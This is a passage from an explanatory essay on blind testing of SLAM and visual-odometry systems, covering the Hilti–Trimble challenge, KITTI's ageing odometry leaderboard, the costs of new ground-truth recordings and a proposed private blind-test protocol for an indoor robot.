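More accurate sensor data makes this easier. In 2022, Hilti promised to release precise laser scans of selected sites after the challenge. Matching a recording's laser data to such a scan can recover the path. Nair and colleagues describe another challenge that obtained its ground truth this way, with an accuracy of about 10 cm. That might not be accurate enough to win a contest among good laser systems, but it could help an agent tune a camera system. For the 2026 challenge, Hilti and Trimble kept the laser measurements private, so researchers can't use them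 to study laser-based SLAM or check the ground truth.

Accepting code instead of trajectories lets the organiser keep the test recordings private too. But the organiser then has to pay for computing and isolate each program so that it can't send the recordings out. Entrants have to package their software and may not be able to see why it failed. These demands may discourage people from entering. The ECMR 2025 Workshop on SLAM in Challenging Environments lists 31 users and 13 submissions, whereas 62 teams entered the SLAM part of the Hilti–Trimble challenge. The comparison is weak, though, because Hilti–Trimble also offered prize money.

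### Hidden scenes that resemble the public ones

A blind test can have the same weakness as a badly divided held-out set. KITTI's data comes from one station wagon driven in and around Karlsruhe. AIcrowd, describing a rival SLAM challenge, objects that such driving is mostly straight ahead with small turns. A system can therefore do well on KITTI's hidden sequences and still fail with a hand-held camera.

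SOFT2, the top entry on KITTI's odometry leaderboard, cites a paper on recalibrating KITTI's cameras. An entrant can work out a better calibration from the public sequences, and it will also lower the error on the hidden sequences if the same cameras recorded them. This is a real improvement for KITTI's car, but another car would need its own calibration, so this part of the gain wouldn't transfer.

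The Hilti–Trimble challenge used one building site and one type of camera, although its five public runs cover at most half of the ten levels listed on the challenge page. For 2023, Hilti had added new sites and a 700 kg construction robot that vibrates strongly when it turns. Such changes better test how well a system transfers to new conditions, but they make a poor score harder to interpret. The organiser should therefore also run an unchanged, well-known system on the new scenes.

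### Ageing test sets and new recordings

KITTI's odometry benchmark went online in March 2012. Its three best entries have translation errors of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55%, so neighbouring entries differ by 1 cm per 100 m. The second and third cite papers from 2015 and 2014. Differences this small may be weak evidence of which system is better. In 2013, KITTI stopped scoring stretches shorter than 100 m because errors in the satellite-based ground truth had biased the results.

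Old benchmarks have also had more time to enter language models' training data. Ma and colleagues expect this problem with their own benchmark, because they plan to release it publicly and its tasks could then end up in future training data.

Replacing the scenes helps with both problems, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. If the organiser has the entrants' code, it can run the earlier systems on the new scenes. If it has only their trajectories, it has to ask every team to submit again, and some teams will no longer exist.

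New recordings also take a lot of work. For the 2023 challenge, Nair and colleagues worked in a new building with more than 4,000 m² of floor space and an underground car park with more than 7,500 m². They measured reference points with a survey-grade laser scanner. To calibrate the robot, they recorded its motion sensor overnight for about 11.5 hours, then put the robot on a pallet and shook it with a pallet jack. They also designed a floor marker that the robot's laser could detect with a median error of 2.3 mm in tests.

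Measuring ground truth only at such markers costs less than tracking the whole path with motion-capture cameras and works beyond their range, but it can miss errors between the markers. Simulation costs even less, because a new random seed can produce a new scene for almost nothing. Simulated images may lack the blur, dirt and lighting faults that make real odometry fail, so good results in simulation still need confirmation on real recordings.

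The developer of the small indoor robot can arrange a blind test without a public server. A colleague outside the project could record new places and keep both the recordings and the ground truth. The developer would hand over the original and tuned versions in containers without network access. Once per release, the colleague would run both and return only the mean difference in error and the number of scenes in which each version lost track. Confirming a gain of 0.5 cm would still take about 46 independent scenes. If the tuned version failed badly in one scene, the colleague could let the developer investigate that recording and would then replace it with one from a new place.
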